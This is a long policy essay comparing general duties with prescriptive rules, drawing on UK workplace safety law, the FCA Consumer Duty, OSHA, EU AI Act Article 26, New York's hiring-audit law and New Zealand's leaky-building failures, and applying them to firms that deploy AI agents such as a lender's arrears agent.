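A lender that monitors its agent carefully will discover harm, which may later count against it. Under the Consumer Duty, harm that nobody could have expected becomes foreseeable once the lender has seen it happen. The lender may also have to disclose its findings. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the widow of a man killed in a train collision asked for the railway's internal report on the accident. The House of Lords ordered the railway to hand it over, because preparing for a lawsuit had not been the report's dominant purpose. Someone suing over an accident can therefore use a report that was written to prevent further accidents.

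British law already reduces firms' incentive to avoid looking for harm. A firm under the Consumer Duty must monitor outcomes, so a lack of data is itself a breach. An employer facing prosecution under the 1974 Act must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, which is difficult without records. But a firm can comply with both duties by looking where it expects to find little harm.

A lender may be tempted not to look for faults in its AI agent, because finding and reporting them can cost more. Suppose a fault has cost customers £200,000. If the lender doesn't look for it, the regulator has a 20% chance of finding it, and would then order compensation and impose a £2 million fine. The expected cost of not looking is 20% of £2.2 million, or £440,000. If the lender finds and reports the fault, it is certain to pay the £200,000 in compensation, plus any fine. Looking is therefore cheaper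 only if that fine is below £240,000, which is 88% less than the fine for a fault the regulator finds.

Now suppose the regulator would also fine the lender £500,000 for inadequate monitoring, and has a 50% chance of noticing it. Not looking would then cost £690,000, so the lender would report the fault even if the fine were as high as £490,000. Missing monitoring is usually easier to spot than a hidden fault, so this is a practical way to change the incentive. The example leaves out the harm that builds up while nobody looks, and the many managers who would look anyway.

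Aviation offers a precedent for treating firms leniently when they report their own faults. The US Federal Aviation Administration generally spares an airline a civil penalty if it discloses an inadvertent breach before the agency learns of it, stops the breach at once and fixes the cause. A similar rule for AI deployers could cover faults they find and correct promptly, but not those they hid or allowed to recur. This would reward firms for looking for faults, but they would still need to compensate customers, whose losses are the same whoever finds the fault.

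Some respondents to the FCA's testing proposal wanted AI Live Testing kept separate from supervision, presumably so that firms could be frank about failures. Complete separation would go too far, because the FCA might learn of continuing harm and be unable to act. A regulator could also require all lenders to collect the same basic data, such as broken plans and the results of a monthly random sample. Careful lenders would then no longer look worse than their competitors just because they counted their failures.

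## How breaches are investigated, proved and punished

Most breaches of Britain's health and safety duty never reach a court. An inspector who finds a danger usually tells the employer to fix it, and HSE prosecutes only a small share of the cases it investigates. The FCA handles breaches of the Consumer Duty in much the same way. The two systems differ more in disputed cases, where an employer on trial has to prove that it did enough, but the FCA has to prove that a financial firm did too little.

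### Inspections and notices

Under section 20 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an inspector can enter a workplace at any reasonable time, test or seize dangerous equipment, copy documents and require people to answer questions. Prosecutors cannot use those answers against the person who gave them. At the warehouse with the scheduling algorithm, the power to copy documents would probably cover the record of targets and breaks, from which an inspector would learn more than from walking round the warehouse.

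If an inspector thinks an employer is breaking the law, the inspector can serve an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for putting things right. A prohibition notice stops an activity that the inspector thinks carries a risk of serious personal injury. It can take effect at once, and the inspector doesn't have to identify a breach. Either notice can offer a choice of remedies, which suits a duty that lets the employer decide how to comply. An employer can appeal to an employment tribunal. The appeal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice normally stays in force until the tribunal has ruled.

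HSE can use these powers against services as well as machinery. In July 2026 it issued its first prohibition notice against an occupational health provider, according to the lawyer Kevin Bridges in *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*. The provider's untrained and unsupervised staff were checking workers' health so poorly that the workers were at risk of irreversible harm. HSE could presumably also stop a warehouse from using scheduling software that created a risk of serious injury.

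The table compares HSE's results for 2024/25 with the latest figures. These come from Bridges and from *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), the law firm Gordons' notes on HSE's July meeting. The two sources give different totals for prosecutions.

| | 2024/25 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforcement notices** | Over 4,400 | Over 4,800 |
| **Prosecutions** | 246 | 250 (Gordons) or 265 (Bridges) |
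| **Conviction rate** | 96% | 88% |
| **Total fines** | Over £33 million | Over £34 million |

HSE therefore issues about 18 notices for every prosecution. It also made almost 15,000 proactive inspections in 2025/26. HSE (2026) reports that, of the 5,387 investigations of non-fatal incidents due for completion that year, it completed 95% within 12 months of the incident. That is quick for a criminal investigation, but the arrears agent holds 200,000 conversations in that time, so for a fault in an AI system, the power to stop an activity quickly probably matters more than the power to prosecute.

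Prosecution has also become much rarer. There were 672 convictions in 2015/16, according to the British Safety Council's *HSE flags fall in convictions for safety breaches as concern*, compared with about 220 in the Gordons figures. HSE suggested that inexperienced inspectors and more challenges from defence solicitors might explain the early part of the fall.

### How courts set the fine

Fines for breaching the general duties have no upper limit. Courts in England and Wales set them using the Sentencing Council's guideline *Health and Safety Offences, Corporate Manslaughter and Food Safety and Hygiene Offences* (2015), which has applied since 2016. The court rates the employer's culpability and places the offence in one of four harm categories, based on how serious and how likely the possible harm was. These ratings and the employer's annual turnover determine the starting point for the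 fine.

Suppose the warehouse ignored pickers who complained that they could meet their targets only by cutting through the forklift aisles. Ignoring workers' concerns points to high culpability, and a medium likelihood of death puts the offence in harm category 2. The starting points for that category are:

| Annual turnover | Low culpability | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up to £2 million** | £5,000 | £30,000 | £54,000 | £100,000 |
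| **£2 million to £10 million** | £9,000 | £54,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| **£10 million to £50 million** | £40,000 | £240,000 | £450,000 | £800,000 |
| **£50 million and over** | £100,000 | £600,000 | £1.1 million | £2 million |

The fine for a warehouse business with a turnover of £30 million would start at £450,000, within a range of £220,000 to £1.2 million. The court could set a higher fine if the breach endangered many pickers or if a forklift killed one of them. It would normally add whatever the business had saved by breaking the law, since offending should not be cheaper than taking precautions. If the business had made serious efforts to control the danger, the starting point might fall to £40,000.

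Since June 2025, the Sentencing Council has expected courts to go beyond these ranges for companies with turnovers far above £50 million, according to the barristers' chambers 2BR (2025). Before then, it only allowed them to do so. Directors can also face up to two years in prison if the company's offence resulted from their consent, connivance or neglect.

### What the employer has to prove

In *R v Chargot* (2008), a dumper truck had overturned and killed its driver, and nobody had seen it happen. The House of Lords rejected the defence's argument that prosecutors should have to specify what the companies had done wrong. The 1974 Act requires a result, so prosecutors only have to prove that the employer did not achieve it, by showing that the work exposed somebody to a real risk. An accident at work will often be enough to show this, but prosecutors may need to explain a less obvious danger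 in more detail.

Section 40 of the Act then makes the defendant prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The defendant only has to show that this is more likely than not, but putting the burden on the defendant at all is still a large departure from ordinary criminal law. If the jurors think there is a 40% chance that the employer could not reasonably have done more, they must convict under section 40, whereas that much doubt would lead them to acquit in most criminal trials.

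The Court of Appeal accepted in *R v Davies* (2002) that section 40 cuts into the presumption of innocence. Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing digger had crushed one of his subcontractors to death. The court still upheld his conviction, for several reasons:

- The purpose of the Act is to protect people, and those who choose to run a business accept the regulation that comes with it.
- The prosecution must first prove that the defendant owed the duty and that the required standard of safety was not met.
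- The defendant knows what precautions it took and why, and in complicated cases it may be the only party with the relevant expertise.
- The defendant did not face prison.

The last reason stopped applying when Parliament introduced prison sentences for these offences in 2008. In *R v AH Ltd & Anor* (2021), a nursing home company and its director asked the Court of Appeal to reconsider *Davies*. A resident had died of burns from scalding bathwater. The defence argued that HSE now has ample powers to investigate and that expert witnesses for both sides routinely explain what was practicable. It added that prosecutors must prove every element of dangerous driving, although road accidents injured more than 160,000 people in 2018.

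The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, mainly because the House of Lords had approved *Davies* in *Chargot*, when the new prison sentences were already law. That settles the law, but it doesn't really answer the comparison with dangerous driving. A better answer is that anyone can see the state of a road and the speed of a car, while outsiders mostly can't see which safeguards a company chose.

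This reasoning only partly fits AI deployers. The arrears lender knows what it tested, what it spent and which complaints it ignored, so it is fair to make it explain those choices. But it may know little about why the model misreads distressed customers. If only the supplier knows, the main justification in *Davies* supports putting the burden of proof on the supplier. However, the fall in HSE's conviction rate to 88% suggests that defendants can win despite section 40.

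### Enforcement of the Consumer Duty

The FCA's *Enforcement Watch 2*, a newsletter published on 7 July 2026, describes how the regulator has used the Duty in its first three years. The FCA intervened 382 times in the last financial year, but that figure covers all its rules and includes everything from conversations to formal restrictions. It has also commissioned about 30 "skilled person" reviews that refer to the Duty, in which an independent expert examines a firm at the firm's expense. The law firm Linklaters warns that the FCA is increasingly willing to base investigations on these experts' findings.

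The FCA often restricts a firm's business before anyone has established a breach. It may invite the firm to accept a "voluntary requirement", or it may impose a requirement on its own initiative. A firm has less freedom to refuse a voluntary requirement than the name suggests, because both sides know that the FCA can impose similar terms.

One fund manager accepted a voluntary requirement after failing to show that it gave customers fair value or actively monitored their outcomes. The requirement barred it from taking new investors, launching funds or charging fees to the funds it already managed. The firm is now in liquidation, though the FCA does not say that the restrictions caused this. A firm that lacks evidence can therefore face severe restrictions even before an investigation establishes what happened to customers.

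The FCA required a claims management company, a firm that pursues compensation for customers for a fee, to stop regulated work immediately. The company's customers had spray foam insulation in their homes. The FCA was concerned that some had paid to remove the foam without benefiting, and that others had lost claims because of potentially false documents from the firm. The company completed the actions required and then gave up its authorisation.

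By July the FCA had 11 open investigations into possible breaches of the Duty, up from six in January. Six of the 11 concern insurers, including two whose operational failures kept customers out of their accounts and delayed complaints. Another concerns a small financial adviser that may not have carried out or documented fair value assessments. The FCA's descriptions don't mention AI, but a faulty AI agent handling arrears could easily cause the same delays.

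The FCA reported no fine for breaching the Duty. It opened its first investigation only in August 2024, after saying it would give firms time to adapt, so the absence of a fine isn't evidence that the Duty is ineffective. In one intervention under the Duty and related rules, insurers were expected to pay £200 million in redress to about 270,000 motorists whose vehicles they had undervalued, or roughly £740 each. But without contested penalties, tribunals have few opportunities to decide what "foreseeable harm" means.

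If the FCA fines a firm, it normally bases the penalty on revenue from the part of the business at fault. It removes any profit from the breach, then takes up to 20% of that revenue, depending on the breach's seriousness. A lender with £20 million of relevant revenue and a breach in the middle of the scale would face £2 million before adjustments. Under its rulebook, the FCA must show that the firm was "at fault in some way". If the firm takes the case to the Upper Tribunal, the FCA must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, with no equivalent of section 40 to help it.

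### Compensation without a lawsuit

Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty. The FCA used its power under section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 to remove that right so that firms would have time to adapt.

A borrower can still sue on other grounds. An older FCA rule requires lenders to treat customers in arrears with forbearance and due consideration, and a borrower who loses money through a breach can claim damages. The Consumer Credit Act 1974 also lets a court rewrite a loan if the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair. If the borrower alleges unfairness, the lender has to prove that the relationship was fair, much as an employer has to prove its defence under section 40.

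Borrowers whose losses are too small for a lawsuit can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for customers and can award more than £400,000 in serious cases. It considers the regulator's rules when judging what is fair, so customers can rely on the Consumer Duty there even though they cannot sue under it. The decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, and a customer who doesn't can still go to court.

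In *British Bankers Association v FSA*, a 2011 case about payment protection insurance, banks argued that the regulator and the Ombudsman could not use the regulator's broad Principles to make them pay compensation, because customers could not sue for breaches of those Principles. The High Court disagreed. It held that the restriction applied only to lawsuits, and that a firm's failure to follow the Principles was plainly relevant to whether it had treated a customer fairly. The court also upheld guidance telling firms to consider redress for customers who had not complained.

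Redress for people who haven't complained is essential if harm is widespread. In the earlier example, the arrears agent's 1,200 unaffordable plans cost distressed customers £360,000. If 5% of them complain and win, the lender pays £18,000 and keeps its faulty agent. Sometimes one complaint helps others. In one case in the FCA's newsletter, the Ombudsman had awarded redress to a client who bought shares in the firm that gave them financial advice. It took both that award and pressure from the regulator to get the firm to agree to buy back shares from others on the same basis.

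Firms complain that the Ombudsman's test is unpredictable, because the Ombudsman can find against a firm that believes it followed the rules. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed requiring the Ombudsman to treat conduct that complied with the relevant FCA rules as fair. This would help firms least where the relevant rule is the Consumer Duty, because somebody would still have to decide whether the firm had avoided foreseeable harm.

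### What an American regulator has to prove

The American counterpart to Britain's general duties at work is the General Duty Clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses it mainly where no specific standard applies. To prove a breach, OSHA must establish all of the following:

- A condition or activity at the workplace created a hazard.
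- The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
- The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm.
- A feasible measure would have eliminated the hazard or materially reduced it.

In 2010 a killer whale called Tilikum drowned a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida. OSHA argued that SeaWorld should have separated trainers from its whales with barriers or a minimum distance. SeaWorld's incident reports and its special precautions for Tilikum helped to show that it recognised the danger. After the death, the company adopted measures like those OSHA proposed, which helped to show that they were feasible. A federal appeals court upheld the finding against SeaWorld in 2014 by two votes to one.

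OSHA lost its case against A. H. Sturgill Roofing, whose employee had collapsed while working on a hot roof and later died. In 2019 the commission that reviews OSHA's decisions dismissed the case because OSHA had proved neither that the heat was excessive nor that its proposed measures would have worked. A British court would still have asked whether the work exposed the man to a real risk. If the work did, the company would have had to show that it could not reasonably have done more.

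Employers risk much less under the American General Duty Clause. The maximum penalty for a serious breach was $16,550 in 2025, and federal criminal penalties for a worker's death apply to wilful breaches of specific standards, not to breaches of the clause.

In July 2025 OSHA proposed to stop applying the clause to hazards inseparable from certain "inherently risky" professional activities, such as live performance and motorsport. It cited Brett Kavanaugh's dissent in the SeaWorld case, written when he was an appeals court judge, which argued that the government should not regulate the ordinary risks of sport and entertainment. The clause would still apply to most workplaces. But a similar exception in AI law could cause problems for regulators, because a deployer might describe occasional false answers as an inherent part of using a language model.

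### Do vague duties give fair warning?

A firm can reasonably object that it can't know what a duty to "avoid foreseeable harm" requires until a regulator has punished somebody. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights addresses this concern for criminal offences, which must be clear enough for people to foresee, with a lawyer's help if necessary, what would make them liable.

Courts have nevertheless accepted some very broad offences. In *R v Misra* (2004), two doctors who had failed to treat a patient's fatal infection argued that gross negligence manslaughter was too uncertain, but the Court of Appeal upheld their convictions. If a jury may decide whether negligence was bad enough to be a crime, it should arguably be able to decide whether a guard rail was reasonably practicable. SeaWorld's complaint that it lacked fair notice also failed, because it already took the kind of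 precautions that OSHA wanted.

Enforcement practice also reduces the problem. Many employers receive a notice explaining what is wrong well before anyone considers prosecution. Under the Sentencing Council's guideline, culpability may be low if nothing had indicated a risk, which in the warehouse example cuts the starting point for the fine from £450,000 to £40,000. The FCA has promised not to pursue conduct that it considers in line with its guidance.

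None of this helps much when a technology is new and nobody has agreed on good practice. A lender could get good legal advice and still not know how often an arrears agent is allowed to fail. Notices and reduced fines limit the damage from a wrong guess, but the lender may still have to withdraw an agent it honestly believed was good enough.

The FCA's preference for agreed restrictions makes this harder. A contested case produces a reasoned decision that other firms can study. A voluntary requirement usually appears on the Financial Services Register, but the FCA may remove it once the firm has fixed the problem. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, adds that nobody can search the Register for firms that have had requirements. The July newsletter helps, and Linklaters considers such information especially valuable because the Duty leaves firms so much discretion. But the newsletter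 mostly describes what worried the FCA, and rarely what would have satisfied it. A regulator of AI deployers could give much fairer warning by publishing anonymised reasons for each restriction, including which safeguard it eventually accepted.

### Proving a case against the arrears lender

Suppose the lender's logs show that the agent arranged unaffordable plans in 12% of its conversations with acutely distressed customers. A regulator thinks the lender should have passed those customers to trained staff. The supplier refuses to reveal how well its software can detect distress. The table adapts each model to financial harm because neither workplace law covers it.

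| Model | What the regulator must prove | What the lender must prove |
|---|---|---|
| **Section 40** | The agent exposed customers to a real risk of harm | It was not reasonably practicable to do more |
| **Consumer Duty** | A prudent lender would have foreseen the harm and done more | Nothing |
| **General Duty Clause** | The lender or its industry recognised a serious danger, and a feasible measure would have materially reduced it | Nothing |

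Under the section 40 model, the logs would probably be enough to prove the risk, even to the criminal standard. The lender would then have to justify keeping distressed customers away from staff. In the earlier example, giving these customers access to staff cost £600,000 a year and prevented £360,000 of harm, and that cost is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. The lender might reply that the agent could not tell who was distressed, but it would need the supplier's evidence to prove that, so the supplier's silence weakens the lender's defence.

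The FCA would have to show what a prudent lender would have noticed. That is easy if customers had been complaining for six months, or if the lender had tested the agent only on calm, articulate people. It is much harder in the first weeks after launch, when even a careful lender might not have seen the pattern. The FCA could still restrict the agent's use while it investigated, which could protect customers even if the case for a fine was weak.

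The regulator would have to prove the most under the American model. It would need evidence, perhaps from complaints or internal emails, that the lender or other lenders already recognised this danger. It would also have to prove that a transfer to staff would have worked. An agent that cannot recognise distress won't transfer the right customers, so under this model the supplier's silence weakens the regulator's case. Lenders and suppliers would both have a reason to avoid finding out how the agent fails.

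On this evidence, the section 40 model is the best at getting information out of firms, because a deployer that might have to prove its defence has good reason to demand test results from suppliers before it buys. A bank can probably get them, but a small lender often can't, and it would be unfair to punish it for a refusal it could not overcome. A duty on suppliers to disclose what they know, like the one in section 6 of the 1974 Act, would make the reversed burden much easier to justify.

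## General duties and prescriptive rules compared on their record

Governments have hardly ever tested a general duty against a prescriptive rule on the same problem, so comparisons have to draw on separate records. The record for AI deployers is short. Two laws set out specific steps for them: Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which does not apply yet, and New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software, which has applied since July 2023.

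### What Article 26 requires

Article 26 covers deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for hiring, managing workers and assessing creditworthiness, and AI safety components in products such as machinery. Most of its duties combine a fixed step with something the deployer has to judge for itself.

| Subject | Fixed step | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | Use the system as the developer's instructions specify | Which measures are "appropriate" to ensure this |
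| **Human oversight** | Assign it to people | Whether they have the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| **Input data** | None | Whether data under the deployer's control are relevant and "sufficiently representative" |
| **Monitoring** | On finding a risk, suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities | When there is reason to think a risk exists |
| **Serious incidents** | Report them immediately, to the developer first | Whether the system caused the incident |
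| **Logs** | Keep those under the deployer's control for at least six months | Whether to keep them longer |
| **Workers** | Tell them and their representatives before using the system at work | Very little |
| **People affected** | Tell them if a listed system makes or helps to make decisions about them | Very little |

All deployers must also cooperate with the authorities and use the developer's information in any impact assessment that data protection law requires. Public authorities must register their use of most listed systems. Police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect must generally request authorisation within 48 hours.

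If the warehouse with the scheduling software were in the EU, Article 26 would probably cover it, because the high-risk list includes software that monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks according to their behaviour. An inspector could quickly check whether the warehouse had kept logs and notified workers. But it could do both while pickers still had to cross the forklift aisles to meet their targets. A case about that danger would depend on the duties of oversight and monitoring, which are worded nearly as openly as a general duty. Article 26 would not require the warehouse to keep the pickers safe, which is left to other laws.

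Human oversight is the most doubtful of these safeguards. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) criticised the oversight requirement in a draft of the Act. AI systems often produce too many results for people to check each one, rare failures are hard to find even in a good sample, and people may react too slowly to prevent the harm. Oversight therefore helps mainly with faults that recur, and only if somebody notices the pattern. Reed and colleagues add that people who approve an AI system's suggestions may eventually do so without checking them. This can happen even to a warehouse supervisor with all the training and authority that Article 26 requires, after reviewing a couple of hundred schedules.

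The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, Article 26 can serve as a drafting model, but it will have no results to assess. Once the duties apply, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for a small or medium-sized firm).

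### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has had poor results. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias each year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The auditor calculates "impact ratios". If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. As a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. But Local Law 144 requires only the audit and the disclosures, so the employer may publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, subject to other laws against discrimination.

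For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices were from the 267 employers with open jobs in the city.

These numbers are consistent with widespread disobedience but don't prove it. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might send its notices by email, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell a breach from an exemption.

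The city's definition makes it easy for an employer to be exempt. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview 35% therefore needs an audit. If another employer uses identical software but reverses those weights, it doesn't need one, although the same bias affects its applicants.

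Publishing an audit is also risky for the employer, because rejected applicants can use a bad result as evidence in a lawsuit. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then withheld it. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination case can cost much more.

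Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a state audit, published in December 2025, of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, but state auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to find breaches, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The department agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

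WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. Algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. More investigators should catch employers that ignore Local Law 144, but they won't help applicants whose employers have stayed outside the law's definition. A general duty not to use discriminatory hiring software would have covered those applicants.

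### Deaths at work since 1974

The general duties of 1974 have the longest record. The TUC's *Trade unions mark 50 years of life-saving legislation* (2024) cites an official figure of 651 deaths at work in the year Parliament passed the Act. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) gives 495 for 1981, 217 for 2005/06 and a provisional 126 for 2025/26, the lowest outside the pandemic years. That is 0.37 deaths per 100,000 workers. Figures from before 1981 leave out the self-employed, so the true fall since 1974 is larger than these numbers suggest.

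The TUC estimates at least 14,000 fewer people have died since the Act became law, though it accepts the Act was not the only cause. Alan Spence, a former chief statistician at HSE, tried to separate the causes in a companion paper to Ashton's essay on the Robens Report. He found that the fatal injury rate fell by 88% between 1974 and 2019/20, or 4.8% a year. But it had already been falling by 3.5% a year in the 1960s, under the old detailed rules.

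If that earlier trend had continued for 45 years, the rate would have fallen by

1 − (1 − 0.035)⁴⁵ ≈ 80%

The actual rate ended up about 40% lower than it would have been if the old trend had continued. That is a large difference in lives, but much smaller than the one a simple comparison with 1974 would give. The Act may deserve credit for more than this gap, because improvements usually get harder to find, or for less, because dangerous industries were shrinking.

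Mining and manufacturing employ a far smaller share of workers than they did in 1974. Research commissioned by HSE found that the reported rate of non-fatal injuries fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003. The change in the mix of jobs would have cut the rate by about 20% on its own, which is some 60% of the fall. The remaining 40% reflects all other causes, including better safety standards.

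Spence also compared Britain with other industrial countries. Britain's fatal injury rate fell about as fast as those of France, Poland, Spain and Canada. Its non-fatal rate fell by 4% a year, faster than in France, Spain and the United States but slightly slower than in Germany. Since these countries were losing factory jobs too, he concluded that the 1974 system contributed to the decline, particularly in non-fatal injuries.

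That is a fair judgement about the system as a whole, but it is a much weaker basis for comparing general duties with rules. Spence assumed that none of the other countries had the same system as Britain, but did not examine their laws. A 1989 directive has required EU countries to impose a broad duty on employers, and the United States has its General Duty Clause, so the comparison countries had general duties too.

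The record is worse for harm to health. Self-reported stress, depression and anxiety caused by work rose by 131% between 1990 and 2019/20. Some of that increase probably reflects greater willingness to report these conditions, and some reflects the growth of service jobs. The 1974 Act covers mental health as fully as physical injury, but a broad duty doesn't guarantee equal progress on every harm it covers.

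### What inspections and compulsory planning achieved

A randomised study gives much clearer evidence about enforcement. California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In the years after an inspection, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injury claims and 26% lower injury costs than the others. The researchers found no detectable effect on jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

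Regulators usually inspect places where something has already gone wrong, which makes inspected firms look worse than others. Random selection avoids this bias, so the study gives good evidence that inspections prevented injuries. Both groups had to follow the same rules, so the study did not test the form of the law. Those rules included detailed standards and a process duty to run an injury prevention programme, so nobody can tell from the results whether inspectors would achieve more or less under a general duty. A fault in an arrears agent may also be harder to spot than an unguarded saw, because it may show up only across thousands of transcripts.

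In the 1990s, 14 American states had a process duty requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. Massachusetts, for example, required a plan but did not make the factory carry it out. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without these laws. Factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others, and were more likely to change their production methods to avoid creating pollution. The effect faded after about six years.

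Requiring firms to plan can therefore change what they do, even when the law sets no target. The evidence is weaker than the evidence from California because states chose whether to adopt the laws, and those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Factories also reported their own releases, and a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Bennear compared a planning requirement with no requirement, not with a general duty or a limit on emissions.

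The fading effect is a reason for caution about relying on risk assessments, because firms may make the cheap improvements first and then file much the same plan each year. AI deployers might keep finding new problems for longer because their systems change often, but a lender using AI could still copy last year's assessment after a major update to its system.

### What the Consumer Duty has saved and cost

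The FCA's best-known estimate of the Consumer Duty's benefits is for premium finance, which lets customers pay for insurance monthly, usually with interest. The FCA's *Premium Finance Market Study* (2026) estimates that lower charges save customers about £157 million a year.

To reach that figure, the FCA looked at 26 firms. Their average interest rate, expressed as an annual percentage rate (APR), fell from 23.3% at the end of 2022 to 19.2% at the start of 2026. On a typical policy, this saves the customer about £8 a year for a car and £3 for a home. The FCA then assumed that firms outside the sample had made similar cuts, and that customers bought about as many of these policies as in 2022. As a rough check, 15 million car policies and 8 million home policies, the numbers for 2023, would give:

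15 million × £8.46 + 8 million × £2.82 ≈ £149 million

The arithmetic is sound, but the cause of the saving is less certain. When it announced its annual report, the FCA (2026) said it had delivered the saving "using Consumer Duty fair-value rules". The market study lists several reasons for the cuts, including regulatory attention, a lower Bank of England base rate and firms' own wish to offer better value. The base rate is a weak explanation over the whole period because it was no lower at the start of 2026 than at the end of 2022. But the FCA had no comparison group of lenders outside the Duty, so it can't show how much prices would have fallen anyway.

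The FCA also points out that the firms it challenged directly cut their rates by 7 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points for the whole sample. But those firms started from much higher rates. Their cut from 37.6% to 30.5% was a proportional reduction of 19%, compared with 18% for the whole sample. The direct challenge therefore seems to have made little proportional difference, unless the other firms cut their rates because they expected to be challenged next.

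Customers may not keep the whole saving either. The FCA rejected a ban on interest partly because insurers would probably raise premiums to recover the lost income. The same could happen on a smaller scale after voluntary cuts, but the estimate holds premiums constant. Sobers (2026), in *FCA fails to act on premium finance insurance rip-off*, reports that the consumer group Which? believes many monthly payers may still be paying too much.

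The costs are equally hard to determine. In its 2021 consultation, the FCA estimated that firms would spend between £689 million and £2.4 billion preparing for the Duty, and then £74 million to £176 million a year complying. These were forecasts, and the FCA has since said that some firms did more than it intended. It did not put a total value on the expected benefits.

If the Duty caused the entire £157 million saving, that saving in this one market would nearly cover even the highest estimate of annual costs. But the figures aren't directly comparable, because lower interest mostly moves money from firms to customers, whereas compliance uses staff time that could have gone to something else. The transfer may be well worth having, especially as many people pay monthly because they can't afford the full premium. A proper evaluation would count it separately from harm the Duty prevented, such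 as borrowers entering plans they couldn't afford.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 shows how an outcome-based law can fail when the harm stays hidden. The Act replaced detailed local bylaws with a national code that described how buildings should perform. Outer walls, for example, had to provide "adequate resistance" to moisture. Builders could follow official guidance or show that another design would work as well, and owners could hire private certifiers, rather than use the local council, to approve the work.

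During the 1990s, many builders in New Zealand put up houses with flat roofs, small eaves and a smooth, plaster-like cladding fixed directly to the frame. Water that got behind the cladding couldn't drain away. The authorities also accepted untreated timber for the frames, and it rotted quickly once wet. A house could look sound from outside for years. In 2009, the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected and that the total cost was NZ$11.3 billion.

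The law also gave owners little hope of compensation by the time they found the damage. They had to sue within ten years of the building work, and many builders had closed their companies. Local councils often ended up paying because they had inspected much of the work and could not close down as the builders had.

In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May blamed a lack of accountability. The law had given builders more freedom over their methods without ensuring that anyone checked or answered for the results. Parliament replaced the Act in 2004, phasing out private certifiers and introducing licences for builders and designers. New guidance required a drained cavity behind riskier cladding, and stricter standards brought back treated timber.

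The performance-based code was not the only cause of New Zealand's leaking buildings. Official guidance wrongly accepted untreated timber, and guidance was also at fault over the cladding at Grenfell Tower. Vancouver had thousands of leaking apartments in the same period under a more prescriptive building code. A detailed rule protects people only if those who write it understand the hazard, and in both places builders were using designs that didn't suit a wet climate. New Zealand's particular mistake was to loosen its control over building methods before it had a reliable way to observe outcomes.

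A lender could repeat that mistake with its arrears agent, because unaffordable repayment plans can look successful for months. If the supplier has closed by the time the harm appears, and the only outside check came from an assessor the supplier paid, the lender will be in much the same position as the councils.

### Which form suits which conditions

These records don't show that either form is better in general, but they do suggest where each one tends to work.

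| Condition | Form to rely on most | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Known hazard** | Prescriptive rule | Accidents at power presses fell by two-thirds after new rules in 1965 |
| **New hazard** | General duty | HSE could apply the 1974 Act to AI without waiting for a new law |
| **Measurable harm** | General duty, with published data | The FCA could compare insurers' interest rates and question the highest |
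| **Hidden harm** | Process duty and fixed tests | New Zealand's houses looked sound while their frames rotted |
| **Large firm** | General duty | It can afford experts and has the data to judge its own risks |
| **Small firm** | Prescriptive rule or precise guidance | Small financial firms have asked the FCA for more explanation |
| **Strong regulator** | General duty | The FCA had the staff to review firms' reasons for their prices |
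| **Weak regulator** | A few rules that are easy to check | New York struggled even to check published audits |

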